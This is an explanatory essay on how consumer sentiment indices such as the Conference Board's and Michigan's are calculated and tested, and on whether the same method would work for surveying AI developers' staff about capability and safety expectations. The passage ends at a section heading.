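# Surveying AI developers' staff about near-term risk: what consumer sentiment indices offer and where the method fails

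## What is a sentiment index, and how is its number made?

A sentiment index is a single number that researchers compute from the shares of favourable and unfavourable answers to a fixed set of survey questions. The best-known examples cover American households. The University of Michigan has surveyed consumers about their finances and the economy since 1946, and the Conference Board, a non-profit research organisation for business, has done so since 1967. Each now asks a sample of people the same few questions every month and publishes its index within weeks. The Congressional Research Service, in *Measures of Consumer Confidence*, describes the two indices as attempts to measure consumers' relative optimism. Economists and policymakers watch them for hints of what households will do next.

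Pollsters could also build a sentiment index for artificial intelligence. They would ask the staff of companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) the same few questions every month or quarter. How much of your work can today's models do? How good are their safeguards? Will the models and their safeguards be better or worse six months from now? The pollsters would combine the answers into one number, which governments and the public would follow as economists follow consumer confidence. Such an index is appealing because these employees see new systems before outsiders do. How useful it would be for anticipating milestones depends on what goes into it and how it is calculated.

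### The Conference Board's index

The Conference Board asks five questions. In two, respondents rate current business conditions in their area as good, normal or bad, and describe local jobs as plentiful, not so plentiful or hard to get. In the other three, they predict whether business conditions in six months will be better, the same or worse, whether there will be more or fewer jobs, and whether their family's income will be higher or lower. Each question has one positive, one negative and one neutral answer.

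The Conference Board's *Consumer Confidence Survey Technical Note* (2011) contains the whole calculation, which runs in four steps.

1. Statisticians adjust the percentage giving each answer for the season, so that holidays, weather and the school year do not show up as changes of mood.
2. For each question they divide the positive percentage by the sum of the positive and negative percentages. The result is the question's relative value. Neutral answers drop out.
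3. They divide each relative value by the average relative value of the same question in 1985 and multiply by 100. The year 1985 is the base period, the time whose result counts as 100.
4. They take the simple mean of the five results.

The figures for November 2010, when confidence was low, illustrate the calculation. Of those surveyed, 17.8% expected better business conditions in six months, 13.7% expected worse, and 68.5% expected no change. The relative value is 17.8 divided by the sum of 17.8 and 13.7, or 0.57, so the people who expected no change had no influence on it. Asked about present jobs, 4.0% said they were plentiful and 48.8% said they were hard to get, for a relative value of 0.08. As percentages of their 1985 averages, the relative values had a mean of 24.7 for the two questions about the present and 79.9 for the three about the future. The overall index, the mean of all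 five, was 57.8.

The mean of the two questions about conditions now is called the present component (the Conference Board's "Present Situation Index"), and the mean of the three questions about conditions in six months is called the expectations component. The overall index is 40% present and 60% future (0.4 × 24.7 + 0.6 × 79.9 = 57.8) because it is a simple mean of all five questions. The weights reflect only the number of questions of each kind, not a theory of how consumers think. With four questions about the present and one about the future, the same procedure would produce an 80/20 index.

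Current data still fit the weights of 40 percent for the present component and 60 percent for expectations. Morningstar reported in *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026) that the index rose from 91.9 to 103.3 in November 2026. The present component stood at 132.8 and the expectations component at 83.6, and 0.4 × 132.8 + 0.6 × 83.6 gives 103.3. After weighting, the present component's 13.7-point gain added about 5.5 points to the index, and the expectations component's 9.9-point gain added about 5.9. Americans rated current conditions far above their 1985 level and their prospects well below it, which the headline figure of 103.3 does not show.

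Averaging the two components can also hide the fact that they moved in opposite directions. Merkle, Langer and Sussman (2004), in *Consumer Confidence*, compared the main American indices over seventeen years and found that near the end of the 1990–91 recession the Conference Board's expectations component rose 40 points while its present component fell by almost 12. The overall index gained about 20 points, which understated the rise in expectations and hid the fall in the present component. A staff survey could easily have the same problem, since an engineer may think poorly of today's models and expect a great deal from the next ones.

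### Michigan's index

The University of Michigan's index also uses two questions about the present and three about the future, but they differ from the Conference Board's. Interviewers ask whether the family is better or worse off than a year ago and whether now is a good time to buy major household items. They also ask whether the family will be better off a year from now, whether the country will have good times financially over the next twelve months, and whether the next five years will bring continuous good times or widespread unemployment. All three questions about the future cover a longer period than the Conference Board's six months.

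The formula appears in the University of Michigan's *Index Calculations*. For each question the researchers take the percentage of favourable replies, subtract the percentage of unfavourable replies and add 100. This is the balance score. It runs from 0, if everyone answers unfavourably, to 200, if everyone answers favourably, and 100 means that the two camps are equal. They round each score to a whole number and compute:

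index = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) / 6.7558 + 2.0

The divisor comes from the base period, 1966. The five scores summed to about 676 that year, so dividing by 6.7558 sets 1966 at 100 before the constant is added. Michigan's survey designers changed how they drew their samples in the 1950s, so the researchers add the constant to keep later results comparable with earlier ones. They used 2.7 from late 1972 until November 1981 and have used 2.0 since.

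If favourable and unfavourable replies balance on all five questions, the scores sum to 500 and the index is 76.0. The lowest possible value is 2 and the highest is about 150. *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (Reuters, 2026) reported a reading of 55.7, up from 51.5 in November. Under the formula, a reading of 55.7 means the scores sum to about 363, an average of 73, so unfavourable replies outnumbered favourable ones by an average of about 27 percentage points per question.

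Michigan's weighting of present against future is close to the Conference Board's, though it is calculated differently. The trading-software site MQL5 gives a divisor of 2.6424 for the present component in *University of Michigan United States Current Conditions* and 4.1134 for the expectations component in its *Economic Calendar*. These add up to 6.7558, so the overall index is 39% present and 61% future. The figures in the University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) match this weighting, with components of 44.7 and 47.3 combining to the published 46.3. The split is not exactly 40/60 because the two questions about the present had slightly lower scores in 1966, on average, than the three about the future.

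### One set of answers through both formulas

Merkle and his co-authors applied both methods to the same answers, with 65% of people favourable and 35% unfavourable on every question. The Conference Board's method gave 104 and Michigan's gave 98. But their example has no neutral answers and uses one base value for all five questions, and much of the difference between the methods lies in how they handle neutral answers and base values. The table below includes neutral answers and base values that vary by question. All of its data is invented, and it is calculated as if both organisations had asked the same five questions.

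| Question | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable | Relative value | Base value | Question index | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business now | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100 | 110 |
| Jobs now | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 125 | 100 |
| Business ahead | 24% | 60% | 16% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 80 | 108 |
| Jobs ahead | 18% | 55% | 27% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80 | 91 |
| Income ahead | 28% | 65% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100 | 121 |

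The Conference Board's method averages the five question indices, which gives 97.0. Michigan's method divides the sum of the five balance scores, 530, by 6.7558 and adds 2.0, which gives 80.5. The people and their opinions are the same in both cases, so a level on one scale has no direct meaning on the other. For November 2026, the Conference Board's index was 103.3 and Michigan's was 51.5. Some of that gap arises because the two organisations ask different questions, but the gap does not show that one survey found cheerful Americans and the other gloomy ones.

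The Conference Board's index also moves more than Michigan's. Merkle and colleagues found that between December 1985 and December 2002, the Conference Board's index ranged over 97 points and Michigan's over 48, and a one-point move in Michigan's went with a move of about two points in the Conference Board's. A headline that consumer confidence "jumped ten points" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the index.

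Michigan's and the Conference Board's methods can also disagree because they treat neutral answers differently. Suppose 20% of people answer a question favourably and 10% unfavourably, and a month later many neutral people have taken a side, so the figures are 40% and 25%. Michigan's balance score rises from 110 to 115, but the Conference Board's relative value falls from 0.67 to 0.62 because the unfavourable group has grown faster in proportion. The balance score measures how far favourable answers outnumber unfavourable ones in the whole sample, while the relative value measures the favourable share among people with a definite opinion. Anyone designing a survey of AI staff has to choose between them, and the choice will matter most when many respondents have no firm view.

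A third American index shows how much of the method is convention. ABC News and *Money* magazine left out expectations and asked three questions about the present. They subtracted the unfavourable percentage from the favourable one for each question, then averaged the results. The index could run from −100 to +100 and had no base period.

### What the base period does to the weights

In the Conference Board's method, dividing by a base value changes the scale and also affects how much each question counts. If a question's relative value was 0.40 in the base period and now rises by 0.01, its index rises by 0.01 / 0.40 × 100, or 2.5 points. For a question with a base value of 0.80, the same rise adds only 1.25 points. Although the overall index is a simple mean of the five question indices, a given shift in opinion on the first question moves it twice as far as the same shift on the second.

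This happens in the real index. The Conference Board's technical note omits the five 1985 averages, but they can be estimated from the answer shares and component indices it publishes. Values near 0.58 for business now, 0.38 for jobs now, 0.71 for business ahead, 0.49 for jobs ahead and 0.77 for income ahead reproduce the components for November 2010 to January 2011 to within half a point. With the February 2026 answer shares that Meadowlands Media reposted, they give an expectations component of 72.3, compared with 72.0 in the Conference Board's *US Consumer Confidence Inched Up in February* (2026). For another month, covered in RTTNews' *U.S. Consumer Confidence Unexpectedly Continues to Deteriorate in November*, they give a present component of 71.9, compared with a published 72.0. These estimates are unofficial and may be off by a few hundredths, but the question about present jobs evidently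 carries about twice the weight of the question about future income. This is because Americans in 1985 were less positive about the job market than about their own future income.

Changing the base year can even reverse the direction of the index. Suppose the relative value for present jobs rises by 0.02, the one for future income falls by 0.03, and nothing else changes. With base values of 0.40 and 0.80, the overall index rises by a quarter of a point. If both base values were 0.60, it would fall by a third of a point.

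Michigan's method mostly avoids the problem because it adds the five scores and divides the total by a single number. Each additional percentage point of favourable replies to any question adds about 0.15 to the index.

These details matter little for consumer confidence, because household opinion moves within limits and tends to return to earlier levels. Opinion about AI capability may not return. A staff survey might use its first quarter as the base and ask five questions, one of which is whether today's models can do a week of the respondent's work unaided. In the base quarter, 5% say yes and 95% say no. Two years later the split is even, and answers to the other four questions have not changed. The Conference Board's method would raise that question's index from 100 to 1,000 and the overall index from 100 to 280. Michigan's method would raise the overall index from 100 to 122, if the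 other four questions each have a balance score of 100. A reader would think 280 showed a drastic change and 122 a modest one, though both come from the same change in answers to one question.

### The sample behind the number

The calculation relies on the people who answer being representative of those who do not. Both organisations can do much to ensure this when they survey households. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the University of Michigan draws a random sample from a list of all postal addresses in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, and bases each final monthly figure on about 1,000 interviews. Under the design it adopted in 2011, the Conference Board collected about 3,000 completed questionnaires a month and weighted them to match the census by region, age, sex and income.

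Even with such resources, the level of an index depends on method. When the Conference Board changed its survey contractor and sample design, it ran the old and new designs side by side for five months. The new design's readings averaged about 4.5 points higher, mainly because it weighted respondents by age. The index for November 2010 went from 54.3 to 57.8 because of the change in design. Ten years later, in its *Update to Consumer Confidence Survey* (2021), the Conference Board announced a move from post to an online sample. It left the questions and the series back to 1967 unchanged, but replaced the figures for the first four months of 2021 with online results.

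Both organisations ask the same questions, in the same words, of the same kind of sample each month so that months can be compared. This makes changes in the index meaningful even where its level depends partly on arbitrary design choices. The index still fluctuates by chance from month to month. When Michigan interviewed about 500 people a month, the index had to move by 4.8 points before the change was statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Newspapers report many monthly movements smaller than that.

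### Why Katona asked about attitudes

George Katona, the economist who founded the Michigan surveys, wanted to measure feelings rather than collect forecasts. His colleague Richard Curtin said in a radio programme (transcript in WUWM, 2015) that Katona had worked at a bank in Germany after the First World War, when money lost its value so fast that the bank paid him at noon and gave him two hours off to spend it. The experience convinced Katona that feelings affect the economy. In the United States he found no one to fund a survey of them until 1946, when the Federal Reserve approached him about a survey of what households owned and owed, and he slipped his own questions into it.

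Katona's theory concerned spending that people can put off. A family needs food this week, but it can drive the old car for another year. Whether it buys a new one depends on its willingness to buy as well as its ability, and income and savings determine only the ability. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *What do Sentiment Surveys Measure?* (2001) traces this distinction to his books of 1951 and 1975 and reports his argument that surveys capture willingness better than ordinary economic statistics can. The University of Michigan still explains its survey this way. According to the *Survey Description* on its website, optimism makes people ready to make large purchases and take on debt, and when many people become pessimistic at the same time, they put off spending.

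The answers did not have to be accurate predictions to be useful. A household that expects bad times and stops buying furniture affects the furniture trade whether or not the bad times arrive. *Consumer Attitudes*, an early paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats even its index of buying intentions as a measure of willingness to spend rather than a prediction of particular purchases. It scores optimistic replies as 2, middling ones as 1 and pessimistic ones as 0. The average of those scores, multiplied by 100, equals Michigan's balance score.

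The Federal Reserve also paid for Census Bureau surveys that asked households more directly about purchases, first what they intended to buy and later what they expected to buy. According to the history *Observing attitudes, intentions, and expectations*, those programmes failed, while Katona's attitude surveys lasted. Economists disagree about how well the attitudes have predicted anything.

Katona's reasoning does not carry over easily to AI developers' staff. Consumers' moods matter because consumers do the spending. An engineer's optimism may affect which projects she chooses or how hard she works on them, but it has far less effect on whether a model will pass a given test by June. A staff index will be worth following only if the staff know something about future events, and one can check whether they do.

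### Calibration and the Brier score

Sentiment indices do not collect the kind of answer needed to check a forecast. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, whose criticism Merkle and his co-authors discuss, wanted consumer surveys to ask for probabilities instead of asking whether things will be better or worse. A respondent would give, for example, the percent chance that their income over the next twelve months will exceed their income over the past twelve. Merkle's group was unconvinced. In the only test then available, with twelve monthly observations, the probability questions had shown much lower correlations than the ordinary ones. But probabilities have an advantage for judging forecasts, because after a year each one can be compared with whether the respondent's income rose.

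A question about the future is resolvable if a rule fixed in advance will settle its answer. For example, "Will the company's next model score above 80% on this named test before 30 June?" is resolvable if someone has written down which version of the test counts and who will run it. "Will AI be more capable in six months?" is not resolvable, because it comes with no rule for judging what counts as "more capable".

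Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference, across all questions, between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose three engineers each answer the same ten resolvable questions. The first gives 80% to five of the events and 20% to the other five. Four of the first five happen and one of the second five does, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, on each of the eight questions where she favored the actual outcome, and 0.8², or 0.64, on each of the other two. The total is 1.60, so her Brier score, the average over the ten questions, is 0.16.

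The second engineer says 50% to everything. Five of the ten events happened, so he is also perfectly calibrated, but his squared error is 0.25 on every question, which makes his Brier score 0.25. He has told his employer nothing about which events to prepare for. The third engineer leans the same way as the first on every question but gives five events 100% and the other five 0%. She is right eight times, with a squared error of 0 each time, and wrong twice, with a squared error of 1 each time, so her Brier score is 0.20. That is better than the second engineer's score, even though she is badly calibrated. One of the five events she called certain did not happen, and one of the five she ruled out did.

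An ordinary sentiment index provides no inputs for this calculation. The Conference Board's expectations component of 83.6 for November 2026 is not a probability, and whether the shares behind it can be turned into probabilities is a separate question. The Conference Board also does not define what would count as "better" business conditions in May 2027. Resolvable questions provide both a probability and a defined outcome, but ten of them make a small test. Even if 80% were exactly the right probability for each of the five events the first engineer rated more likely, and the events were independent, exactly four would happen only about 41% of the time.

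## Do sentiment indices predict what happens?

Household sentiment and household spending tend to move together. *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?* (Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2003) reports an average correlation of 0.43 between spending and the two main American indices in quarterly data since 1970, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. That correlation alone does not make an index useful to forecasters, because household sentiment partly reflects things they already know about, such as layoffs, rising prices and changes in the value of savings.

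Economists have asked what sentiment adds to a forecast that already includes income, interest rates and other known data. A survey of AI developers' staff would have to pass a similar test. Anyone can make a forecast by extending the trend in published benchmark scores, so the staff's answers will help a forecaster only if they make that forecast more accurate.

### Tests on household spending

Economists usually start with a baseline equation that predicts the next quarter's growth in spending from past values of spending, income and sometimes other variables. They then add the last four quarters of a sentiment index and check how much more of the variation the equation explains. They measure this with the adjusted R², which is the share of variation explained, less a deduction for each extra variable, so adding an index that doesn't improve the predictions can lower the figure.

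Christopher Carroll, Jeffrey Fuhrer and David Wilcox ran the best-known early test in 1994, using Michigan's index and a baseline of past spending and labour income. Garrett and colleagues report that past values of the index alone explained nearly 14% of the variation in spending growth, but only 3% more when added to the baseline variables. Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox concluded that sentiment likely has some extra predictive power, "though probably not a great deal" (quoted in Howrey, 2001, *The Predictive Power of the Index of Consumer Sentiment*).

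Bram and Ludvigson (1998), in *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?*, gave both indices a harder test. Their baseline also included share prices and the three-month Treasury bill rate, and their data ran from 1968 to the third quarter of 1996. The baseline explained about 40% of the variation in total spending growth. The table shows how many percentage points this share changed when they added each index or its expectations component.

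| Added to the baseline | All spending | Motor vehicles | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, overall index | −4 | +5 | −2 |
| Michigan, expectations component | −3 | +8 | −1 |
| Conference Board, overall index | +9 | +5 | +2 |
| Conference Board, expectations component | +12 | +10 | +6 |

Michigan's index, the one economists had studied most, did not improve forecasts of total spending. It did improve forecasts of car purchases, which fits Katona's theory because people can put off buying a car. The Conference Board's index did better, and its expectations component did better still. Bram and Ludvigson left the present component out of their main results because the expectations component had usually forecast better in preliminary runs. Kwan and Cotsomitis (2004), in *Can Consumer Attitudes Forecast Household Spending in the United States?*, found that the expectations component of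 Michigan's survey was also more informative than the overall index about every category of spending they examined.

The results for single questions suggest that a question's subject mattered at least as much as whether it concerned the present or the future. The Conference Board's question about jobs available now, one of the strongest in either survey, added 10 points to the forecast of total spending and 14 to the forecast of car purchases. Its question about jobs in six months added 9 and 10. Michigan's question about whether the family was better off than a year ago lowered the figure for total spending by 3 points, as did both of its questions about the future of the national economy.

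An equation can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Bram and Ludvigson also estimated theirs on data up to 1981 and used it to predict each later quarter, updating it as they went. Adding the Conference Board's index cut the typical error for total spending by 14% between 1982 and 1989 but raised it by 4% between 1990 and 1996. Adding Michigan's index raised the error in both periods. Few of these differences were statistically significant, and they left open whether the Conference Board's index would regain its earlier predictive power.

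Sentiment indices have not improved spending forecasts in any lasting way. By 2004, economists including Ludvigson held that sentiment adds little to spending forecasts that already include other forward-looking data. *Forecasting with Feelings*, by José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols (Kansas City Fed, May 2025), compares forecasts based on past spending and income with the average of six forecasts that also used sentiment. The two tracked each other closely over thirty years, at every horizon from one to four quarters.

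The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) provides the most demanding recent test. It forecasts annual spending growth six months ahead, using only the figures available at the time, before later revisions. The benchmark model uses past spending, disposable income, share prices and bond yields. Since April 2022, adding either Michigan's index or a composite of several sentiment measures has mostly made the forecasts worse, although the model with the composite beat the benchmark in late 2025.

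Results for individual states are no more encouraging. Garrett and colleagues estimated retail sales from sales-tax receipts in 43 states and the District of Columbia. With other variables included, the University of Michigan's national index had a statistically significant relationship with sales growth in 19 of the 44 places. In those 19, adding the index explained an average of 4.6% more of the variation. They concluded that the index had limited practical value at best for forecasting state spending.

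### The move from telephone to web

An index can also move when the economy hasn't changed. Between April and July 2024, Michigan replaced its telephone interviews with web questionnaires. The questions stayed the same, but the average response became noticeably less optimistic. A likely reason is that people present themselves more cheerfully to a live interviewer than in a web questionnaire.

Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated the size of the break by comparing Michigan's index with one from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks the same questions and had not changed its method. They found that Michigan's index was about 9 points too low shortly after the switch. The Chicago Fed's economists compared it with a broader set of measures, including the Conference Board's index, a daily poll by Rasmussen Reports and measures of the tone of news and social media. They did not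 give their statistical model the date of the switch, but it still detected a break in early 2024, with an estimated initial error of about 10 points. By spring 2026, their estimate of the error had grown to between 25 and 30 points.

Those corrections differ enough to change what the index means. Adding 9 points to the December 2026 reading of 55.7 gives about 65, which would still mean the public was gloomy. Adding 25 to 30 gives 81 to 86, above the 76 at which favourable and unfavourable replies balance.

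The larger estimate deserves some caution because Morning Consult's survey accounts for 93% of the movement in the Chicago Fed's composite. The supposed error is therefore largely the gap between Michigan's survey and Morning Consult's, which ask the same questions but now get different answers. The model treats anything peculiar to Michigan's index as error. Web interviewing alone cannot explain why the gap kept growing, since nearly all the other surveys in the comparison are also online, and the Conference Board's own move online had little effect on its index. The Chicago Fed's economists suspect that the new method interacts with the topics Michigan asks about, but their model cannot test this.

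Their results also suggest that the index's earlier accuracy was partly luck. They estimate that before 2024, Michigan's choice of topics lowered the index by 5 to 10 points, while its interviewing method raised it by as much as 15. These errors roughly cancelled until the effect of the interviewing method turned negative, after which both lowered the index.

### Elections

Political loyalty also affects sentiment. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*, by a former Federal Reserve consumption forecaster, says that people report much better sentiment when their own party holds the White House. The divide is striking even though interviewers ask about party only at the end of the survey, to avoid prompting people to think about politics.

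After the midterm elections of November 2026, Michigan's index rose by 4.2 points in early December. The survey's director, Joanne Hsu, said in trend.at's *US-Verbraucherlaune hellt sich unerwartet stark auf* (2026) that sentiment had improved across all income, education, wealth and regional groups. But Menzie Chinn showed in Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) that Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction to those of Democrats and independents after the vote. Since expectations rose overall, Democrats and independents must account for the gain. The size of the swing is still uncertain because only the December survey took place entirely after the election.

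Some of this change could be reasonable, since a household may expect to gain or lose from laws a new Congress might pass. But two of Michigan's three questions about the future are about the country as a whole. The election could not have made the national economy's prospects both better and worse, so at least one group, Republicans or Democrats, changed its answers for reasons other than better information.

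Weighting the sample by age or income does not remove such a swing. If two equally large groups move by the same amount in opposite directions, the index stays the same even though both groups have changed. If one group is larger or reacts more strongly, the index moves, and the movement looks like a change in the economy.

### Low sentiment and steady spending

The connection between sentiment and spending has weakened sharply since the pandemic. Economists at the Chicago Fed calculated the correlation between each index and annual growth in spending over successive ten-year windows. Before 2020, the correlation averaged 0.69 for Michigan's index and 0.60 for the Conference Board's. By early 2026, it had dropped to nearly zero for Michigan's and about 0.35 for the Conference Board's. The decline had begun before 2020, and the pandemic made it much steeper.

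In December 2025, the University of Michigan (2025) reported that consumer sentiment was nearly 30% lower than a year earlier, largely because of high prices and other worries about household budgets. In January 2026, its index stood at 56.4, down from 71.7 a year earlier (University of Michigan, 2026). The present conditions component fell from 75.1 to 55.4 over the same period, and the expectations component from 69.5 to 57.0. Yet inflation-adjusted consumer spending grew by 2.1% over the twelve months to April 2026.

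Michigan's index fell further during 2026, to 46.3 in early October, after the war with Iran had driven up oil prices and inflation. Hsu noted that even after gains in November and December, it was still below its level in January and February, before the conflict. This part of the decline was a response to real events, and Gallup's confidence index was also below its pre-war level.

Dean Croushore, an economist at the University of Richmond, observed in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Sees Flaws in Consumer Sentiment Data* that people who complain about the economy still buy cars. Other economists have looked for what changed after 2020. One study found that Michigan's index had become less sensitive to unemployment and more sensitive to growth in disposable income, and that its average level had dropped for no reason visible in the economic data. Another pointed to key prices that have risen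 faster than earnings. On either account, people's answers may describe their feelings accurately and still be a poor guide to what they will do.

The choice of index can make a forecast misleading. In spring 2026, the Chicago Fed's model predicted spending growth of 1.3% for the year to October with Michigan's index and 2.0% with the composite. An official who relied on Michigan's index would have prepared for a much sharper slowdown.

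### Direction and turning points

Defenders of the indices can accept most of this and still argue that changes in an index are informative even when its level is wrong. If a survey reads 10 points too low every month, its monthly changes are still correct. A sudden fall may be an early sign of a recession, because survey results come out before official figures on spending and output. The former Federal Reserve forecaster at Stay-At-Home Macro found the indices a useful addition to other data, particularly around turning points.

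Howrey tested this defence with a model of economic growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. For each quarter, he ran the model forward 1,000 times with random shocks, took the share of runs that contained a recession as the probability of one, and compared it with what happened between 1961 and 1999. His scores are exactly twice the Brier score, so they are halved here, and lower is better. For a recession within two quarters, always forecasting the historical frequency of 14% would have scored 0.121. The economic model scored 0.062, and adding Michigan's index improved this to 0.055.

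Those scores overstate the model's accuracy, because Howrey had fitted it to the whole period, including the recessions it was supposed to predict. When he refitted it each quarter from 1972 on, using only data up to that quarter, the score was 0.080 without the index and 0.079 with it, a difference within the noise of his simulations. For predicting a recession in the next quarter, the index still improved the score modestly, from 0.075 to 0.069.

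Sentiment helped to confirm the recession of 1990–91 but not to predict it. In the quarter before it began, Howrey's estimate of the chance of a recession within two quarters was 11% when the model included sentiment and share prices, and 19% when it didn't. Two quarters later, with the recession well under way, the estimates were 74% with them and 35% without. Confirming that a recession has started has some value, since official statisticians often need months to do so.

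Howrey also noted that every recession between 1959 and 2000 came with a sharp fall in Michigan's index, though the warning time varied widely. But a sharp fall does not always come with a recession. The index fell by nearly 30% during 2025, and consumers kept increasing their spending.

The argument from direction also requires the survey's bias to stay constant, and Bram and Ludvigson assumed that it did. If the Chicago Fed's estimates are right, the error in Michigan's index grew by 15 to 20 points in the two years after the switch to the web. The index itself fell 15.3 points between January 2025 and January 2026. Such slow drift hardly affects month-to-month comparisons, but it can account for much of an apparent trend over several years.

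### What the indices had in their favour

Household surveys achieved their limited success under favourable conditions. One was that they had many respondents with no connection to each other, so one person's bad week offset another's good one. When Bram and Ludvigson compared the Conference Board and Michigan surveys, the Conference Board had about seven times as many respondents a month, which may be one reason its index forecast better. A larger sample reduces only the errors that people make independently. Michigan's web survey has more respondents than its telephone survey had, but Democrats' answers still shifted in the same direction after an election.

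It also helped that respondents could report on matters close to home. Few people can forecast the national economy, but many know whether the local factory is hiring or whether their own hours are about to be cut. The Conference Board's questions about local jobs and family income improved forecasts of total spending, while Michigan's questions about the nation's next year and next five years did not. The Conference Board's question about future family income helped less than its questions about jobs, adding 6 points compared with 9 or 10.

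Economists also had decades of outcomes to check the answers against. Bram and Ludvigson had 115 quarters of spending data and still could not tell whether the Conference Board's index had lost its predictive power for good. Howrey's four decades of data included six recessions. A quarterly survey of AI developers' staff would need almost 29 years to build a record as long as Bram and Ludvigson's.

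## Can a share of positive answers be read as a probability?

A survey of an AI developer's staff might find that 60% expect more safety incidents next year than this year. A journalist could easily misreport this as a 60% chance of an incident. But a company that had five incidents this year may be almost certain to have at least one next year and still be unlikely to have more than five. The journalist would also be presenting a proportion of people as a degree of belief.

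Suppose the company had no incidents this year, so that "more incidents" and "an incident" are the same event. The share of staff who expect one still doesn't give its probability. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) credits the economist Thomas Juster with a simple reading of yes-or-no answers, that people say yes when they think yes is more likely to be right than no. On that reading, if 60% say yes, each of them puts the chance at 50% or more, and the other 40% put it at 50% or less. The average belief could be as low as 30%, if the first group all think 50% and the second group all think zero, or as high as 80%, if the first group are certain and the second group all think 50%. Conversely, an average belief of 60% is compatible with anything from 20% to 100% of staff saying yes.

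The share can also change much more or much less than the staff's estimates. If every employee's estimate rises from 49% to 51%, the share saying yes goes from zero to 100%. If every estimate rises from 5% to 45%, the share stays at zero.

### Estimating the expected change

Sentiment indices also have a neutral answer, and the relative value leaves out the information it provides. Suppose a staff survey asks whether the next model's score on a named safety test will go up, go down or stay about the same. In one company 30% say up, 10% say down and 60% say unchanged. In another the figures are 3%, 1% and 96%. The relative value is 75% in both companies. If the second company has 100 employees, its figure depends on only four of them, and it would drop to 50% if one person switched from up to down. The balance scores differ, at 120 and 102, but they don't show how large a change the staff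 expect.

Economists often use the Carlson–Parkin method, published in 1975 for surveys of inflation expectations, to estimate the average change respondents expect from the shares who answer "up", "down" and "unchanged". *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method for the Quantification of Qualitative Inflation* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005) sets out the derivation. It assumes that each respondent has an expected change in mind, and that these changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across respondents, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. People answer "up" if the change they expect is above some amount d, "down" if it is below −d, and "unchanged" otherwise.

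Let U and D be the shares answering up and down, and let Φ(z) be the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then:

D = Φ((−d − μ) / σ) and 1 − U = Φ((d − μ) / σ)

The survey supplies U and D, so the economist can look up the matching points on the bell curve. Call them f = Φ⁻¹(D) and r = Φ⁻¹(1 − U). This gives two equations:

−d − μ = fσ and d − μ = rσ

Subtracting the first from the second gives σ = 2d / (r − f). Adding them and substituting for σ gives the mean:

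μ = −d × (f + r) / (r − f)

For the first company, f is −1.28 and r is 0.52. For the second, f is −2.33 and r is 1.88.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Up / unchanged / down | 30% / 60% / 10% | 3% / 96% / 1% |
| Relative value | 75% | 75% |
| Balance score | 120 | 102 |
| Mean expected change (μ) | 0.42d | 0.11d |
| Spread between respondents (σ) | 1.11d | 0.48d |

If d is the same at both companies, the first company's staff expect a rise about four times as large as the second's. If d is 2 points, meaning that people ignore smaller changes, the expected rises are about 0.8 and 0.2 of a point.

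Neither result is a probability. The spread σ measures how far the staff differ from one another, and they could all expect a rise of one point while each is very unsure about it. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, criticises the many economists who have used disagreement between professional forecasters as a measure of each forecaster's uncertainty.

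### Where the method's assumptions fail

The answers alone aren't enough to determine d. Carlson and Parkin assumed that people's forecasts are right on average, so they chose the value that makes the average expected change over the whole period equal the average actual change. One of the main uses of a staff survey is to find out whether engineers are too optimistic, and this method can't be used for that because it sets their average error to zero.

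Henzel and Wollmershäuser avoided the assumption by asking people how wide their band was. They added the question to the July 2004 round of the Ifo World Economic Survey, a quarterly poll of about 1,100 experts in 90 countries. The experts' bands were roughly symmetric, as Carlson and Parkin had supposed, but they were wider where the experts thought current inflation was higher. Expectations calculated with these bands were right on average in most of the countries studied.

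The assumptions fit households less well. Lahiri and Zhao (2015), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, used individual answers to the Michigan survey and found strong evidence that the band changes over time, is lopsided and differs from person to person. They also rejected the assumption that expectations are right on average. The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful. *Measuring Inflation Expectations Using Interval-Coded Data* compares three distributions on answers from Japanese households, and a skewed one with heavier tails fits better than the normal throughout.

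If AI developers' staff resemble the Ifo experts, their band will widen when progress speeds up. They would then answer "about the same" for an improvement they would have called "up" in a slow year, and an estimate that holds d constant would understate the progress they expect.

People also choose the neutral answer when they expect a change. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested questions on subjects such as future earnings. Many people picked "stay the same" when the survey offered it, but further questioning showed that a substantial proportion of them expected changes of more than half a percent. The bank removed the option, though respondents can still type in a change of zero.

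The formula also gives no usable result when nobody answers "down", because f is then minus infinity, and this will be common in surveys about AI. Henzel and Wollmershäuser avoid this by adding 1/(2n + 1) to the empty category, where n is the number of respondents, and subtracting the same amount from the "up" category. Suppose 90% of staff expect a capability score to rise, 10% expect no change and nobody expects a fall. The corrected formula gives a mean expected rise of 3.8d with 20 respondents and 2.6d with 200, solely because the correction is smaller in the larger sample.

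### The case for asking directly

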